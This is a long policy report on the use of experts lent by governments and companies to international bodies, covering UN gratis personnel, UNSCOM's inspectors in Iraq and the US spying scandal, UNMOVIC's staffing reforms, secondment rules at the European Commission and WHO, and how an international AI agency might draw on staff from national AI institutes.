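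The old imbalance remains clearest among associate experts. The resolution did not affect them, and many later move into staff posts. Some developing countries have responded by paying for their own. China, which in 1998 criticized gratis personnel for upsetting the geographical balance, sponsored 70 associate experts in 2022 and 2023, more than any country except Germany. Latin America and the Caribbean had none.

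These figures predate the budget cuts of 2025 and 2026, so they cannot show whether managers have again turned to governments to fill the gaps. The pressure on managers resembles that of the mid-1990s. Member states would find it hard to track a return to gratis personnel, as the Secretariat told the advisory committee that its personnel system records them inconsistently and that officials must collect some of the data by hand.

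The resolution still forbids borrowing experts for financial reasons, but the cuts could make that rule easier to evade. When the UN abolishes a specialist's post, a borrowed expert can do the same work without improperly filling an authorized post. Once the specialist has left, a manager can also truthfully say that the UN lacks the expertise, which is the first of the two grounds for accepting a loan.

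## Weapons inspectors lent by governments for Iraq

The phase-out at UN headquarters did not affect the specialists whom governments lent for the disarmament of Iraq. They worked for the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council created in April 1991 as part of the ceasefire that ended the Gulf War. UNSCOM had to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range over 150 km, then monitor Iraqi factories and laboratories so that the programmes could not restart. The IAEA had a similar task for nuclear weapons.

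Surveys at the European Commission found that most lent experts identified with the Commission, but the governments that lent them were its partners. UNSCOM borrowed people from the United States and Britain, which had just fought Iraq, and sent them into Iraq's most secret military sites. They could enter any site without notice, copy any document and take photographs from the air. The inspections therefore offered excellent cover to any government that wanted to study Iraq's army for its own purposes.

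### Why UNSCOM borrowed its inspectors

Few people had produced chemical or biological agents in bulk or loaded them into weapons. UNMOVIC, which later replaced UNSCOM, reported in its review *Observations and Lessons Learned* that these people came from very few states and that suitable missile engineers and munitions specialists were also scarce. Most such experience comes from government programmes, so UNSCOM needed governments to release the people who had it.

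UNSCOM also had no money to hire them. In October 1991 its first executive chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, told the Security Council that it still lacked an approved budget and had only short-term posts. Many of those involved expected the work to take no more than a year. UNSCOM relied on donations and frozen Iraqi assets until December 1996, when it began to receive a small share of Iraq's oil revenue. The United Nations puts UNSCOM's cash spending at $25 million to $30 million a year. It values governments' help in kind, including aircraft and equipment as well as people, at about twice that. Paying for everything itself would have cost UNSCOM about $75 million to $90 million a year.

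UNSCOM's permanent offices were small, with 41 staff in New York, 23 in Bahrain and 69 in Baghdad in June 1994, according to the United Nations' *Seventh report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1994). Most inspectors came for a single mission. By the end of 1999, more than 1,000 people from over 40 countries had served on inspection teams.

Public records do not give a full breakdown of the inspectors by nationality, and the British government told Parliament in 1997 that it had no list of them (Hansard, 1997). A Foreign Office minister later counted 300 people sent by Britain since 1991, including 14 from the Foreign Office (Hansard, 1999). The others came from the armed forces, other departments, industry and universities, and the Foreign Office recruited them and usually paid for them. Britain was clearly a major lender, although the 300 cannot all be counted among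 UNSCOM's 1,000 because they include people who worked with the IAEA.

When 77 monitors returned to Baghdad in November 1997 after Iraq had expelled the American inspectors, only four were from the United States, down from six before the expulsion, Inter Press Service reported. Counting inspectors by nationality understates American influence, because Americans also held the posts of deputy executive chairman and, for a time, director of operations, and the United States supplied much of UNSCOM's technology and intelligence.

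### What the loans achieved

UNSCOM had its first team in Iraq within two months of being created, which would have been impossible if the commission had needed to wait for a budget and recruit staff. One group of about 100 international experts then spent two years destroying Iraq's declared chemical weapons. By June 1994 they and their Iraqi colleagues had disposed of more than 480,000 litres of chemical agents and 28,000 munitions.

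In March 1999 a Security Council panel under the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim reviewed the results. *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels Established* (Amorim, 1999) reported that UNSCOM had destroyed or accounted for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles Iraq had imported, and had uncovered a biological weapons programme whose full existence Iraq had concealed until 1995. The panel concluded that most of Iraq's banned weapons programmes were gone, though it still saw serious gaps in the biological field.

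Of the panel's 20 members, 11 came from UNSCOM and three from the IAEA, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, so it was not an independent audit. But later events supported its conclusion. Pomper and Kerr noted in *Verifying Arms Control Agreements* in June 2003 that the United States had found no such weapons in Iraq since the invasion, despite stepping up its search. Lent inspectors were not solely responsible for this. Sanctions and the threat of force put pressure on Iraq, and a senior official who defected in 1995 gave UNSCOM important information.

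According to UNMOVIC, many countries lent their very best experts in the early years and less experienced people later. UNSCOM could not always get the same inspectors back for a second visit to a site, and their replacements spent much of their time learning about the site and the Iraqis who ran it. A core of regular inspectors partly made up for this. But chief inspectors had only three days' training before a mission, and the others learned on the job.

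### What the United States did under UNSCOM's cover

Governments had always given UNSCOM intelligence, and the Council's resolutions called for such help. American U-2 aircraft, for example, photographed sites before inspectors visited them. As long as information went only from governments to UNSCOM, the main risk was that a government would pass on something false or leave something out.

In 1996 UNSCOM began collecting intelligence itself. Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying* reproduces a *Washington Post* article of 8 January 1999 that describes how this worked. Scott Ritter, an UNSCOM inspector and former US Marine officer, had suggested that Israel provide radio scanners to listen to the Iraqi units hiding weapons. Ekéus approved the plan. Inspectors carried the scanners into Iraq and recorded coded messages. UNSCOM could not decode them, so it sent them to Israel, Britain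 and the United States. The messages included warnings that inspectors were on their way. The translations came too late to help with that inspection, but they showed UNSCOM how Iraq concealed things.

UNSCOM soon lost control of what it had collected. According to *Annan Suspicious Of UNSCOM Role* (Gellman, 1999), Ekéus complained to the head of the CIA in September 1996 that UNSCOM had carried out three of these missions and had seen none of the data. In March 1998 the United States took over the operation and installed automatic equipment that sent the messages straight to its National Security Agency. Within UNSCOM, it shared the results only with Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekéus, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer. The agency supplied only partial transcripts, whereas Israel had supplied complete ones.

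The operation became a public scandal on 6 January 1999, when the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* reported that it had also served American efforts against the Iraqi government. The units that hid the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and Lynch (1999) wrote in *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* that one aim was to track his movements. Within two days, US officials had confirmed the eavesdropping and admitted that the United States had kept material unrelated to weapons. They called it a bonus of little practical value and insisted that the operation had stayed within UNSCOM's mandate.

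A second and more serious allegation followed in March. UNSCOM had cameras at Iraqi factories and test sites, and since March 1996 a chain of radio relays had carried the pictures to Baghdad. Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N*, reported that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives and had hidden antennas in them to intercept ordinary Iraqi military communications. Anonymous US government employees told Gellman that Washington had informed neither Ekéus nor Butler, because it did not want its access to depend on a multinational body. They said the CIA had informed Duelfer, who did not return Gellman's calls.

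James Moore, a US Air Force colonel, was UNSCOM's director of operations at the time. According to Gellman, Moore clashed repeatedly with the engineer in charge of the relays, who told UNSCOM very little about the work, and Washington eventually recalled Moore. Gellman does not give the reason for the recall. But the episode shows that a government can recall a lent official who sides with the host organization, a weakness of loans that surveys of experts' loyalty cannot detect.

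### What remains in dispute

The United States never publicly confirmed the story about the relays. In January a senior official had said that Americans on the teams worked only for UNSCOM, though Washington debriefed them afterwards. When Gellman asked about the relays before publishing the March report, government spokesmen declined to repeat a categorical denial. A White House spokesman told CBS News that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM, but would not discuss whether it had acted without UNSCOM's knowledge (*Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*).

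Ekéus doubted the report. He said Iraqi technicians had regularly taken the relay stations apart and would have noticed anything that did not belong there. Gellman's account includes some circumstantial evidence for the allegation. UNSCOM's own technicians had detected unexplained bursts of radio signals when U-2 aircraft flew over, and British intelligence had intercepted an Iranian agent's report that Americans seemed to be eavesdropping from the UN's Baghdad headquarters. But these details also came from anonymous sources, and either could have a different explanation.

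It is also unclear whether UNSCOM received everything relevant from the operation it did know about. US officials said it had, but UNSCOM could not check. It grew so suspicious that the officials arranged for some of its people to inspect the raw material at the National Security Agency. Some press reports also claimed the intercepts had helped the United States choose targets for the air strikes it and Britain carried out in December 1998, but US officials did not confirm this.

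The UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, could not settle these questions. His spokesman said Annan had only rumours and no operational oversight of UNSCOM, which answered to the Security Council, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999). Butler denied that UNSCOM had ever spied for anyone. According to Gellman, he said privately that if the March story was true, he and Ekéus had been "played for suckers".

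The affair did not end the inspections, which Iraq had banned in August 1998. Iraq stopped the monitoring in October, and UNSCOM's remaining staff left just before the December air strikes. But Iraq had for years accused UNSCOM of spying, and after the affair UNSCOM's supporters could no longer dismiss the charge as propaganda. In February 1999 Butler announced that he would not seek another term.

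Lent staff were only part of the problem. Ritter was on an UNSCOM team when he suggested the scanners, but Ekéus approved the plan. UNSCOM's mistake with the scanners was to rely on governments to decode the messages, which let them choose what to give back. The alleged deception with the relays needed both lent equipment and lent technicians. An engineer on UNSCOM's payroll might have found the antennas, but only if UNSCOM had let someone other than the supplier examine the equipment. UNSCOM also still had to take what governments offered when the relays began operating, because the oil money did not arrive until nine months later.

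### How UNMOVIC changed the rules

Amorim's panel recommended that the UN employ inspectors directly wherever it could, limit its use of cost-free staff and draw temporary inspectors from a roster of specialists. It also wanted intelligence to pass only from governments to the inspectors. The Security Council included much of this in resolution 1284 of 17 December 1999, which replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The vote was 11 to none with four abstentions, according to the United Nations.

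Under the resolution, UNMOVIC's staff were to be international civil servants subject to Article 100 of the Charter, from as many parts of the world as possible. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, became executive chairman in March 2000 and worked out the details in an organizational plan, which the United Nations (2000) published that April. It had four main safeguards:

- The UN would pay the staff. UNMOVIC could take cost-free experts only in special circumstances and with Blix's express approval.
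- Specialists from outside could join a roster once they had completed UNMOVIC's training. When UNMOVIC called them up for an inspection, they would work on UN contracts.
- Apart from Blix himself, a single office would receive intelligence from governments. Its head could ask them to clarify something or tell them what would be useful, but could give them no intelligence in return.
- Staff would see sensitive information, such as the timing of inspections, only if they needed it for their work.

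UNMOVIC also bought most of its equipment and set up its own screening laboratory. It could afford this because a share of Iraq's oil revenue funded the commission from the start.

The table compares the two bodies. UNMOVIC's staff figures date from after the 2003 war, when it had left Iraq. The number of countries is UNMOVIC's own figure, and the rest come from the Arms Control Association.

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
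|---|---|---|
| Headquarters staff | Almost all lent by governments; 41 in New York in June 1994 | UN employees on fixed-term contracts; 60 in New York |
| Inspectors | Mostly lent for each mission; over 1,000 people from more than 40 countries in all | UN staff, plus a roster; 383 experts on the roster, from more than 50 countries |
| Training | Three days for chief inspectors | Several weeks for everyone |
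| Equipment | Mostly from governments | Mostly its own |
| Start of inspections | Within two months | After almost three years |

UNMOVIC's first inspections came after a long delay because Iraq did not let inspectors back in until late 2002, not because of UNMOVIC's staffing rules. The delay gave UNMOVIC time for training that UNSCOM never had.

The rules left governments a smaller role. UNMOVIC still borrowed from them some unusual instruments, such as ground-penetrating radar, and a few specialists, mainly medical and communications staff. The exception for communications is surprising, because the technicians in the relay affair had done similar work. Governments' views also reached UNMOVIC through the College of Commissioners, a panel of experts that advised Blix. Its members served as individuals, but some expressed national views. UNMOVIC thought this useful because it let members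 of the Security Council raise concerns informally before a dispute reached the Council.

### Trust gained and expertise lost

The clearest change from UNSCOM to UNMOVIC was that governments knew less about which of their nationals worked there. Britain had recruited, administered and usually paid for the people it sent to UNSCOM. In October 2002, according to Hansard (2002), a minister could say only that, as far as the government was aware, seven British nationals worked full-time for UNMOVIC, which had no duty to tell London whom it hired. A government that does not know who its nationals in an inspectorate are will find it harder to debrief them or reward them for favours, but it can still approach them privately or encourage an intelligence officer to apply.

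UNMOVIC believed that its broad mix of nationalities made it impossible for Iraq to accuse every team of a hidden agenda. UNMOVIC was judging its own work, and it had only a few months to test this belief, because the inspections lasted from late 2002 until March 2003. American forces were gathering in the Gulf at the time, so Iraq may have cooperated because it feared an invasion, whatever it thought of the inspectors.

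UNMOVIC kept about a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff. Blix's plan shows that about two thirds of the professional staff had already left by April 2000, before the new contracts existed. Most of the loss therefore came from the long break in inspections and the uncertainty about UNSCOM's future, rather than from the push for independence. Blix gave those who remained no automatic right to a UN contract, but he let them compete for the new jobs and wanted them to pass on what they knew.

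UNMOVIC ran short of experienced people once inspections began. Blix had separated the staff who planned and carried out inspections from those who analysed the results, and had intended people to move between the two groups. Instead, the groups competed for the same few experts, because UNMOVIC had to inspect sites and write reports for the Security Council at the same time. Experts lent by governments might have eased the shortage but would not have removed it, since UNSCOM had also struggled to cover every speciality.

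Paul Hatt, a British defence official who served as one of the UNSCOM commissioners advising its chairman, gives a view from the lenders' side in *Misunderestimated Arms Control* (2001). He expected intelligence analysts to keep informal links with their old agencies whoever employed them, and thought these links could bring in fresh information. He advised the inspectorate to pay the analysts itself if possible, so that they knew whom they worked for, and its leaders to allow for the analysts' national ties when using their work. He also wanted scientists from many countries, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, to examine the evidence, because governments would then trust the results more.

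Ekéus and Butler both objected to governments using UNSCOM for their own ends, though neither had been able to prevent it. Ekéus recalled that in 1991 American team leaders had reported their findings directly to Washington, and that he had stopped this. But a chairman could stop only the practices he knew about. UNMOVIC's rules gave better protection against hidden ones by reducing the number of people and devices that a government could place inside the organization without anyone else choosing them.

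In its review, UNMOVIC concluded that an inspectorate does better to recruit its own staff, even though lent experts are cheap and may be the best qualified. The evidence supports this for a long-running inspectorate with secure funding, but the conclusion is less convincing for an emergency like that of 1991, when UNSCOM had no money and needed weapons experts within weeks. A roster combines some of the speed of a loan with the independence of a UN contract, but only if the organization has trained the people on it beforehand.

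Keeping a roster of trained inspectors means paying for it even when there is nothing to inspect. *Preserving UNMOVIC* (Findlay, 2004) reports that UNMOVIC was still training potential inspectors a year after it left Iraq. Its budget was then about $12 million a year. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, published a proposal to make UNMOVIC permanent, on the grounds that inspectors contributed by states in the next crisis would be unevenly trained and suspected of bias. The Security Council instead ended UNMOVIC's mandate in 2007, which also ended the funding for the roster's training.

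## Experts lent by companies: the European Commission and the World Health Organization

Until the end of 2008, some companies had employees on secondment in departments of the European Commission, which regulates companies. Some of the weapons inspectors whom Britain sent to Iraq also came from industry, but UNSCOM did not make rules for their employers. The World Health Organization (WHO) has barred secondments from companies since 2016, although it still accepts people from charities and universities.

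### Company employees at the Commission

Under the Commission's rules of June 2006, SNEs could come from private firms as well as public bodies. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, later said that the Commission had to have a temporary need for specific knowledge and that its head of personnel had to approve each case. The rules contained no criteria for approval, so the head of personnel had wide discretion.

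Companies were already lending employees to ministries in Germany. In 1998 the federal government set up an exchange programme with industry, according to ALTER-EU's *Bursting the Brussels Bubble* (2012), a book by a coalition that campaigns for tighter rules on lobbying. BASF, Siemens, Volkswagen and other companies took part, but only about ten officials went to companies in return. In October 2006 the television programme *Monitor* revealed that hundreds of company employees had worked in German ministries, some of them for years. The journalists behind the story, Sascha Adamek and Kim Otto, then looked for similar cases in Brussels and published a book about them in early 2008.

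They found at least 34 SNEs on company payrolls. Fourteen were German. Siim Kallas, the commissioner responsible for staff, implied to a member of the European Parliament that the idea had come from Germany. If the Commission had about as many SNEs then as in early 2011, when it had 1,098, company employees made up about 3% of them. Most of the 34 worked in the departments for research, energy and transport, and enterprise and industry. Their employers included Audi, Deutsche Telekom, the accounting firm KPMG and the coal producer Ruhrkohle.

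Several of these experts worked on matters that directly affected their employers. A KPMG manager helped to specify tax rates for a directive on company taxation, information that a firm of tax consultants can use. A Ruhrkohle employee helped write a Commission policy paper that stressed coal's contribution to a secure energy supply and promised money for technology to reduce carbon dioxide emissions. These were clear conflicts of interest, but ALTER-EU does not show that they changed the result. Showing that would require comparing the drafts with what the Commission's own officials would have written.

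In the best-known and most disputed case, a BASF manager who specialized in testing toxic chemicals joined the Commission's enterprise department in 2001. According to ALTER-EU, the manager belonged to an internal working group on REACH, the EU law that makes companies provide evidence that their chemicals are safe. BASF and other chemical companies were lobbying hard against the law at the time. When the negotiations shifted to the member states, the manager moved to the German economics ministry and presented its position to members of the European Parliament.

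Günter Verheugen, the commissioner for enterprise, denied that the manager had helped to prepare the draft law. ALTER-EU's book calls the manager an external expert whom BASF still employed, but its earlier press release, *European Commission Fails to Act Against Conflicts of Interest* (2008), refers to a "temporary administrator". That term may mean that the Commission itself employed the manager, in which case a ban on company-paid SNEs would not have prevented the arrangement.

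One former SNE from a company spoke to the investigators anonymously. The German transport ministry had put the expert forward, and the Commission let them draft directives like one of its own officials. The expert thought the EU had gained useful knowledge and the company had benefited just as clearly, from the contacts and from work on a subject that mattered to it.

### How the Commission ended the practice

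The Commission defended itself mostly on procedure, telling the Ombudsman that its rules had allowed few such secondments and that each had needed approval. Verheugen said he would never have tolerated company-paid staff in his department, although ALTER-EU counted three there. Hoedeman (2008), in *Conflicts of Interests in the EU*, asked whether, and by what criteria, the Commission had assessed these people before they started. Approval by the head of personnel was a weak safeguard because the rules did not specify what to look for.

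Kallas largely agreed with the critics. In January 2008, after questions from the European Parliament, he stopped new secondments from employers that were not clearly in the public sector. In March, ALTER-EU was still calling on the Commission to announce an end to the practice and disclose all recent cases. The Commission did not formally tell its departments about the change until June.

The delay affected a Greek lawyer from the private sector. The trade department interviewed him in January 2008 and then accepted him, subject to approval by the personnel department. It warned him not to resign before he had a firm offer, but in March he left his job and went to Brussels to look for a flat. Later that month the personnel department turned him down. In 2010 the Ombudsman found maladministration because the Commission had failed to inform its departments and so had acted inconsistently.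 The Ombudsman had earlier proposed a payment of at least €1,000, which the Commission refused.

The harm the Ombudsman documented came from the way the Commission introduced the ban. He made no finding on whether company employees had influenced policy, and he rejected the lawyer's claim of discrimination because he knew of no law against treating experts from the private and public sectors differently.

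Some members of the European Parliament opposed the ban itself. In a question to the Commission, *Onlogische wijzigingen in de implementatie van besluit C(2006)2033*, Bobošíková (2008) complained that the ban was causing serious professional and private problems for many experts from the Czech Republic and other countries. She objected that it excluded companies under public law as well as private ones. A country that had moved public work into companies could therefore lose more candidates than one that had kept it in ministries.

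The European Commission partly answered this in its decision of November 2008, which admits staff of some publicly funded bodies and lets the commissioner for personnel make exceptions for company employees. The commissioner must report regularly on these exceptions, but only to the Commission. ALTER-EU objects that the European Parliament has no control over the exceptions, so the Commission could readmit company experts if it found them useful.

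Germany kept its programme but restricted it after the federal audit office found that more than 20% of the external experts in ministries had helped to draft legislation relevant to their employers. Since July 2008, such experts have been barred from drafting laws, holding leading positions or working in areas that concern their employer's business, and they should normally leave within six months. The government must report all cases to parliament's budget committee at least once a year, but the campaign group LobbyControl found some cases missing from the reports.

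### WHO's ban on secondments from companies

WHO's *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (2000) presents a committee of experts' review of internal company documents made public through lawsuits in the United States. The committee found that tobacco companies had in some cases paid consultants who held positions at WHO to serve the companies' goals. The companies had also secretly funded a temporary adviser to a WHO committee, which raised doubts about WHO's work on pesticide safety standards.

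The committee concluded that the companies' wider campaign had slowed and undermined tobacco control around the world. It thought it reasonable to believe that the campaign had caused significant harm, though the number of lives affected might never be known. This is stronger evidence of damage than any from the Commission, but the companies concealed their payments, so a ban on open secondments would not have stopped those payments. WHO's *Tobacco control* (2001) reports that one of the committee's main recommendations was for WHO to formally check experts, consultants and advisers for conflicts of interest before using them.

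The ban on secondments came in WHO's *Framework of engagement with non-State actors* (2016), which covers charities and other non-governmental organizations, companies, philanthropic foundations and universities. It states that "WHO does not accept secondments from private sector entities" and allows no exceptions. Its definition of the private sector includes business associations, state-owned firms that behave like private ones, and any organization that is not independent of its commercial sponsors. WHO must also treat a charity or university as a company if companies have enough influence over it, through money or a say in its decisions.

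Companies can still submit evidence to WHO, speak at hearings and help to develop products, though WHO refuses all dealings with the tobacco and arms industries. Companies give evidence at hearings openly, and WHO publishes their submissions where possible. A company employee working inside WHO could influence a text without outsiders knowing which parts came from the company.

### The dispute over foundations and universities

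The ban on secondments from companies probably changed little at WHO. Third World Network, a group that campaigns on development issues, reports in *WHO*, its account of the December 2015 negotiations, that WHO had received 37 secondments from non-state bodies since 2012, none of them directly from a company. WHO's member states had not seen a list of these secondments before.

Most of the argument was therefore about the other lenders. An early draft by WHO's secretariat would have banned secondments from all non-state bodies. Developing countries supported a complete ban and later offered to allow people from universities, but Germany and Switzerland rejected this. The next day both accepted a ban on secondments from companies but insisted on keeping those from universities, charities and foundations. Third World Network does not give their reasons.

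The critics pointed to the posts that some lent staff held. The UN Foundation, a private American charity despite its name, had placed a senior strategist in the Director-General's office. The Gates Foundation, a major funder of WHO's polio work, had an employee managing programme operations in the department responsible for polio. WHO asked lent staff to declare their own interests, but not those of their employers. Four of the eight foundations on the list were less worrying lenders because they were in effect public institutions, such as one under Brazil's health ministry.

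As a compromise, the World Health Assembly, in which all member states vote, let the secondments continue under criteria that the secretariat would write. It asked the secretariat to exclude "managerial and/or sensitive positions", announce posts publicly, promote a fair geographical spread and limit each stay to two years.

The secretariat's 2017 criteria no longer mentioned sensitive positions. They barred lent staff from management and from posts that involve validating or approving WHO's norms and standards. Gopakumar (2017), in *WHO*, pointed out that lent staff could therefore help to prepare a standard as long as someone else approved it. The framework supports this objection, because its definition of standard-setting includes gathering information and preparing the text.

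*Industry, NGOs On Staff At WHO?* (Saez, 2017) describes the debate that followed. Brazil, India, Egypt and several other countries wanted the word "sensitive" back. Egypt also objected that the Director-General would have to waive competitive selection for each post, although the Assembly had asked for public announcements. The EU warned that secondment could become a way into a permanent job. The United States worried instead that WHO would turn away companies and charities on mere suspicion.

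A WHO official replied that the organization understood sensitive positions to be mainly those that involve proprietary or other sensitive information, or setting norms and standards. This definition was broader than the secretariat's own criteria, and the official accepted that WHO should make this clearer. The Assembly only noted the document, and WHO recorded the countries' objections without changing the text.

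### How WHO applies the rule

The framework still governs WHO's dealings with companies and charities in 2026, according to the WHO website. The WHO staff manual repeats the ban on experts lent by companies and gives the detailed rules for other lenders. The table compares these rules with the Commission's.

| | European Commission | WHO |
|---|---|---|
| Company employees | Barred, but the commissioner for personnel can make exceptions | Barred without exception |
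| University staff | Allowed case by case if the university is independent and non-profit | Allowed |
| Staff of charities and foundations | Research organizations case by case; others only by exception | Allowed if the lender is independent of companies |
| Longest stay | Four years, or six in exceptional cases | Two years; five for people from governments |
| Work they cannot do | Manage staff or commit the Commission | Manage or supervise, approve standards, or act as the link to their employer |
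| Reporting | The commissioner reports exceptions to the Commission | WHO publishes each loan from a non-state body, with the reason for it |

WHO's ban on experts acting as a link to their employer is a useful addition. Dutch seconded national experts at the Commission often carried messages between the Commission and their employers, sometimes at the Commission's request. WHO's rule prevents a manager from making such contact part of the job, though it does not stop private conversations.

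The Commission has better protection than WHO against companies that lend staff through another organization. An SNE must have worked for the lender for at least a year, whereas WHO's manual only requires employment there before the secondment begins. Gopakumar described the risk that a company's employee could join a charity and soon afterwards be seconded from it to WHO, but he did not give an example.

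In July 2018 WHO had three people on secondment from non-state bodies. A Japanese university had lent one to work on hepatitis, and the Gates Foundation and the UN Foundation had each lent one to work on polio. According to Third World Network's *WHO Secretariat bypasses FENSA restrictions on private sector secondments* (2020), the following year's report gave no such details, even though the Assembly had asked for each secondment to be justified.

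The same article describes how WHO can use company staff without a secondment. Under a "nil-remuneration contract", someone works for WHO as a consultant while an outside body pays. In 2019 WHO signed one with the company Preva Group, which agreed to provide an employee part-time at WHO's headquarters. The Gates Foundation paid Preva directly for the work, valued in the contract at $415,000. WHO's secretariat reported that the vast majority of such contracts involved universities or foundations, and that it was giving its staff guidance on them.

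Third World Network calls this a secondment through the back door. A consultant is not legally a WHO staff member, but that does little to remove the conflict of interest, because the foundation chose and paid the company and had also given it grants. The article does not identify any decision that Preva influenced, or any WHO standard in which the company had a commercial interest. The contract shows that the ban can miss consultants who do similar work to secondees.

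Lack of money may make such offers more attractive to WHO. In its *158th Executive Board Individual Statement* (January 2026), the NCD Alliance, which campaigns on diseases such as cancer and diabetes, expressed concern about the growing number of proposals involving companies. It urged WHO to apply the framework fully despite its financial difficulties. Its concern covered all kinds of partnerships, not only lent staff.

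### What a company's expert offers and what could go wrong

The best argument for company experts is that they know how an industry works now. Someone who runs chemical safety tests knows which results are reliable and which requirements a laboratory can meet, while an official may only see the finished reports. A company can explain much of this in a public consultation, as ALTER-EU would prefer, but officials then receive prepared answers. An expert who works alongside them can notice a mistake that nobody had thought to ask about.

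Neither the Commission nor WHO has published a measure of how much experts lent by companies help. The Commission evidently wanted them, since it had at least 34, and in 2008 it told the Ombudsman that the Greek lawyer was well qualified. WHO managed without direct secondments from companies between 2012 and 2015, which suggests it could get much of what it needed in other ways, but doesn't show how good the substitutes were.

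An expert's knowledge is usually most valuable on the subjects where the employer has most to gain. A host can keep a chemical company's expert away from chemicals law, as the German rules now require, but it then has little reason to borrow that person. If a government's expert slants a proposal, other governments can still correct it in the Council, but a company's competitors, workers and customers have no comparable right. Few of these groups could afford to keep an expert in Brussels for two years.

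A more specific worry is that lent experts could gain access to the secrets of their employers' competitors. Regulators hold test results, plans and bids that companies would not show one another. A senior Daimler executive was working as a trainee at the German transport ministry while it was choosing a company to build a motorway toll system. Daimler bid for the contract and won it. ALTER-EU does not show that the executive saw rival bids or affected the choice, and it reports no case of an SNE giving a competitor's secrets to an employer. But a losing bidder would have had good reason to doubt that the contest was fair. WHO's framework lists a competitive advantage for one company among the risks it is meant to prevent.

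The job waiting at home may influence a company's expert more than it influences a civil servant, whose ministry may offer little reward for the posting. A company can often estimate what early knowledge of a rule is worth, and can give a bonus or promotion to the person who provides it. The evidence for this concern is thin. The 2011 survey of SNEs took place after the Commission had phased out company employees, so it offers no evidence of their loyalty.

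The secondment rules also preserve this tie. WHO requires lenders to guarantee their staff a right to return, and an SNE must remain in the home employer's service throughout. Resigning would have been the clearest way for the Greek lawyer to remove the conflict of interest, but the Commission told the Ombudsman that he could not then have become an SNE, even if it had approved his application.

A regulator could instead hire people from industry on its own temporary contracts, after they have left their companies. It would have to pay them, and some would still hope to return. In 2017, Zimbabwe asked WHO to impose a waiting period on people joining it from industries that undermine public health. This would weaken their ties to former employers, but it would also make their knowledge of the industry less current.

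## Staff from national AI institutes for an international AI agency

An international AI agency could avoid some of the conflicts of interest that come with company employees by borrowing staff from governments. Since 2023, several governments have set up national AI institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. The institutes' employees have no product to sell and already do much of the work the agency would need. But their governments compete with one another over AI, and some want their own companies to lead.

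### What the technical staff would do

In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked UN members to explore creating an international institution for AI. It would set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when models crossed agreed capability thresholds. The leaders also asked that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted testing. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which sets out these requests, does not cover who would work at the institution or who would pay them.

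Komaitis (2026) reports in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* that more than 30 countries had signed by mid-October. The first list did not include the United States, China or the United Kingdom. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, and Britain has a large testing institute, so most of the institution's first supporters were not among the countries best placed to lend it staff.

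A much more detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt work towards AI that far surpasses humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computing anyone can use to train a model. A technical body would track AI chips, check what their owners use them for, police restricted research, pool information and carry out technical reviews. Its staff would examine the code and data before a large permitted training run. They could later ask for copies of the model and order a pause if its behaviour worried them.

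Article III of the draft creates this body and has the two governments appoint its director-general to a four-year term. It has no rule for recruiting anyone else.

Some of the agency's work would need more common skills. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA's safeguards department uses. IAEA analysts, for example, maintain a database of news, research papers and company announcements, and each analyst covers particular countries. An AI agency could track model releases and chip shipments in the same way. It could also require a confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre, much as states give the IAEA an itemized list of the nuclear material at a site. Krawec considers the database feasible now, but not the hardware lists, because they need a central body with the power to demand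 them.

An agency could probably hire analysts of public sources through ordinary recruitment. People who can read training code and recognize a forbidden technique are much harder to find, so staff loans would matter most for that work.

Other proposals would leave most of the experts where they are. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of national institutes would oversee audits of models, security and company governance, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Komaitis also prefers a network, and cites internet security as a precedent. After a computer worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, countries and companies set up their own emergency teams, which later formed a forum to share information. He wants AI testing centres to develop in the same way, with common standards, accreditation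 and controlled access to models.

A network of national institutes needs few lent experts, since the institutes can test models at home and compare results. A network is less convincing when members suspect one another of cheating, because each institute would be reporting on companies that its own government may want to protect. But a central agency would take testers away from institutes that are still being built.

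### Where the testers work now

The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in June 2026, with experience from companies, universities and non-profit laboratories. Its summer 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, calls it the world's largest and best-funded team working on the risks of advanced AI. This is the institute's own description, but its funding is large. In October the government promised it an additional £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is almost six times the voluntary cash that the IAEA's safeguards department received in 2022, although the government may spread it over several years.

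The American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. The European Commission's AI Office does similar work but is also a regulator. The independent experts who led the drafting of its code of practice doubted that it had enough people to enforce the rules. They wanted 100 full-time staff in its AI safety unit and 200 for the EU's AI law as a whole, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026).

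The AI Office has struggled to fill its existing posts, including senior ones. *Regulating AI Agents* cites reports that attribute this to slow recruitment, internal procedures and pressure to balance hiring among member states. An agency open to all countries would face the same pressure from many more governments. Loaned staff could arrive faster, but only if the agency did not weigh national balance in each loan.

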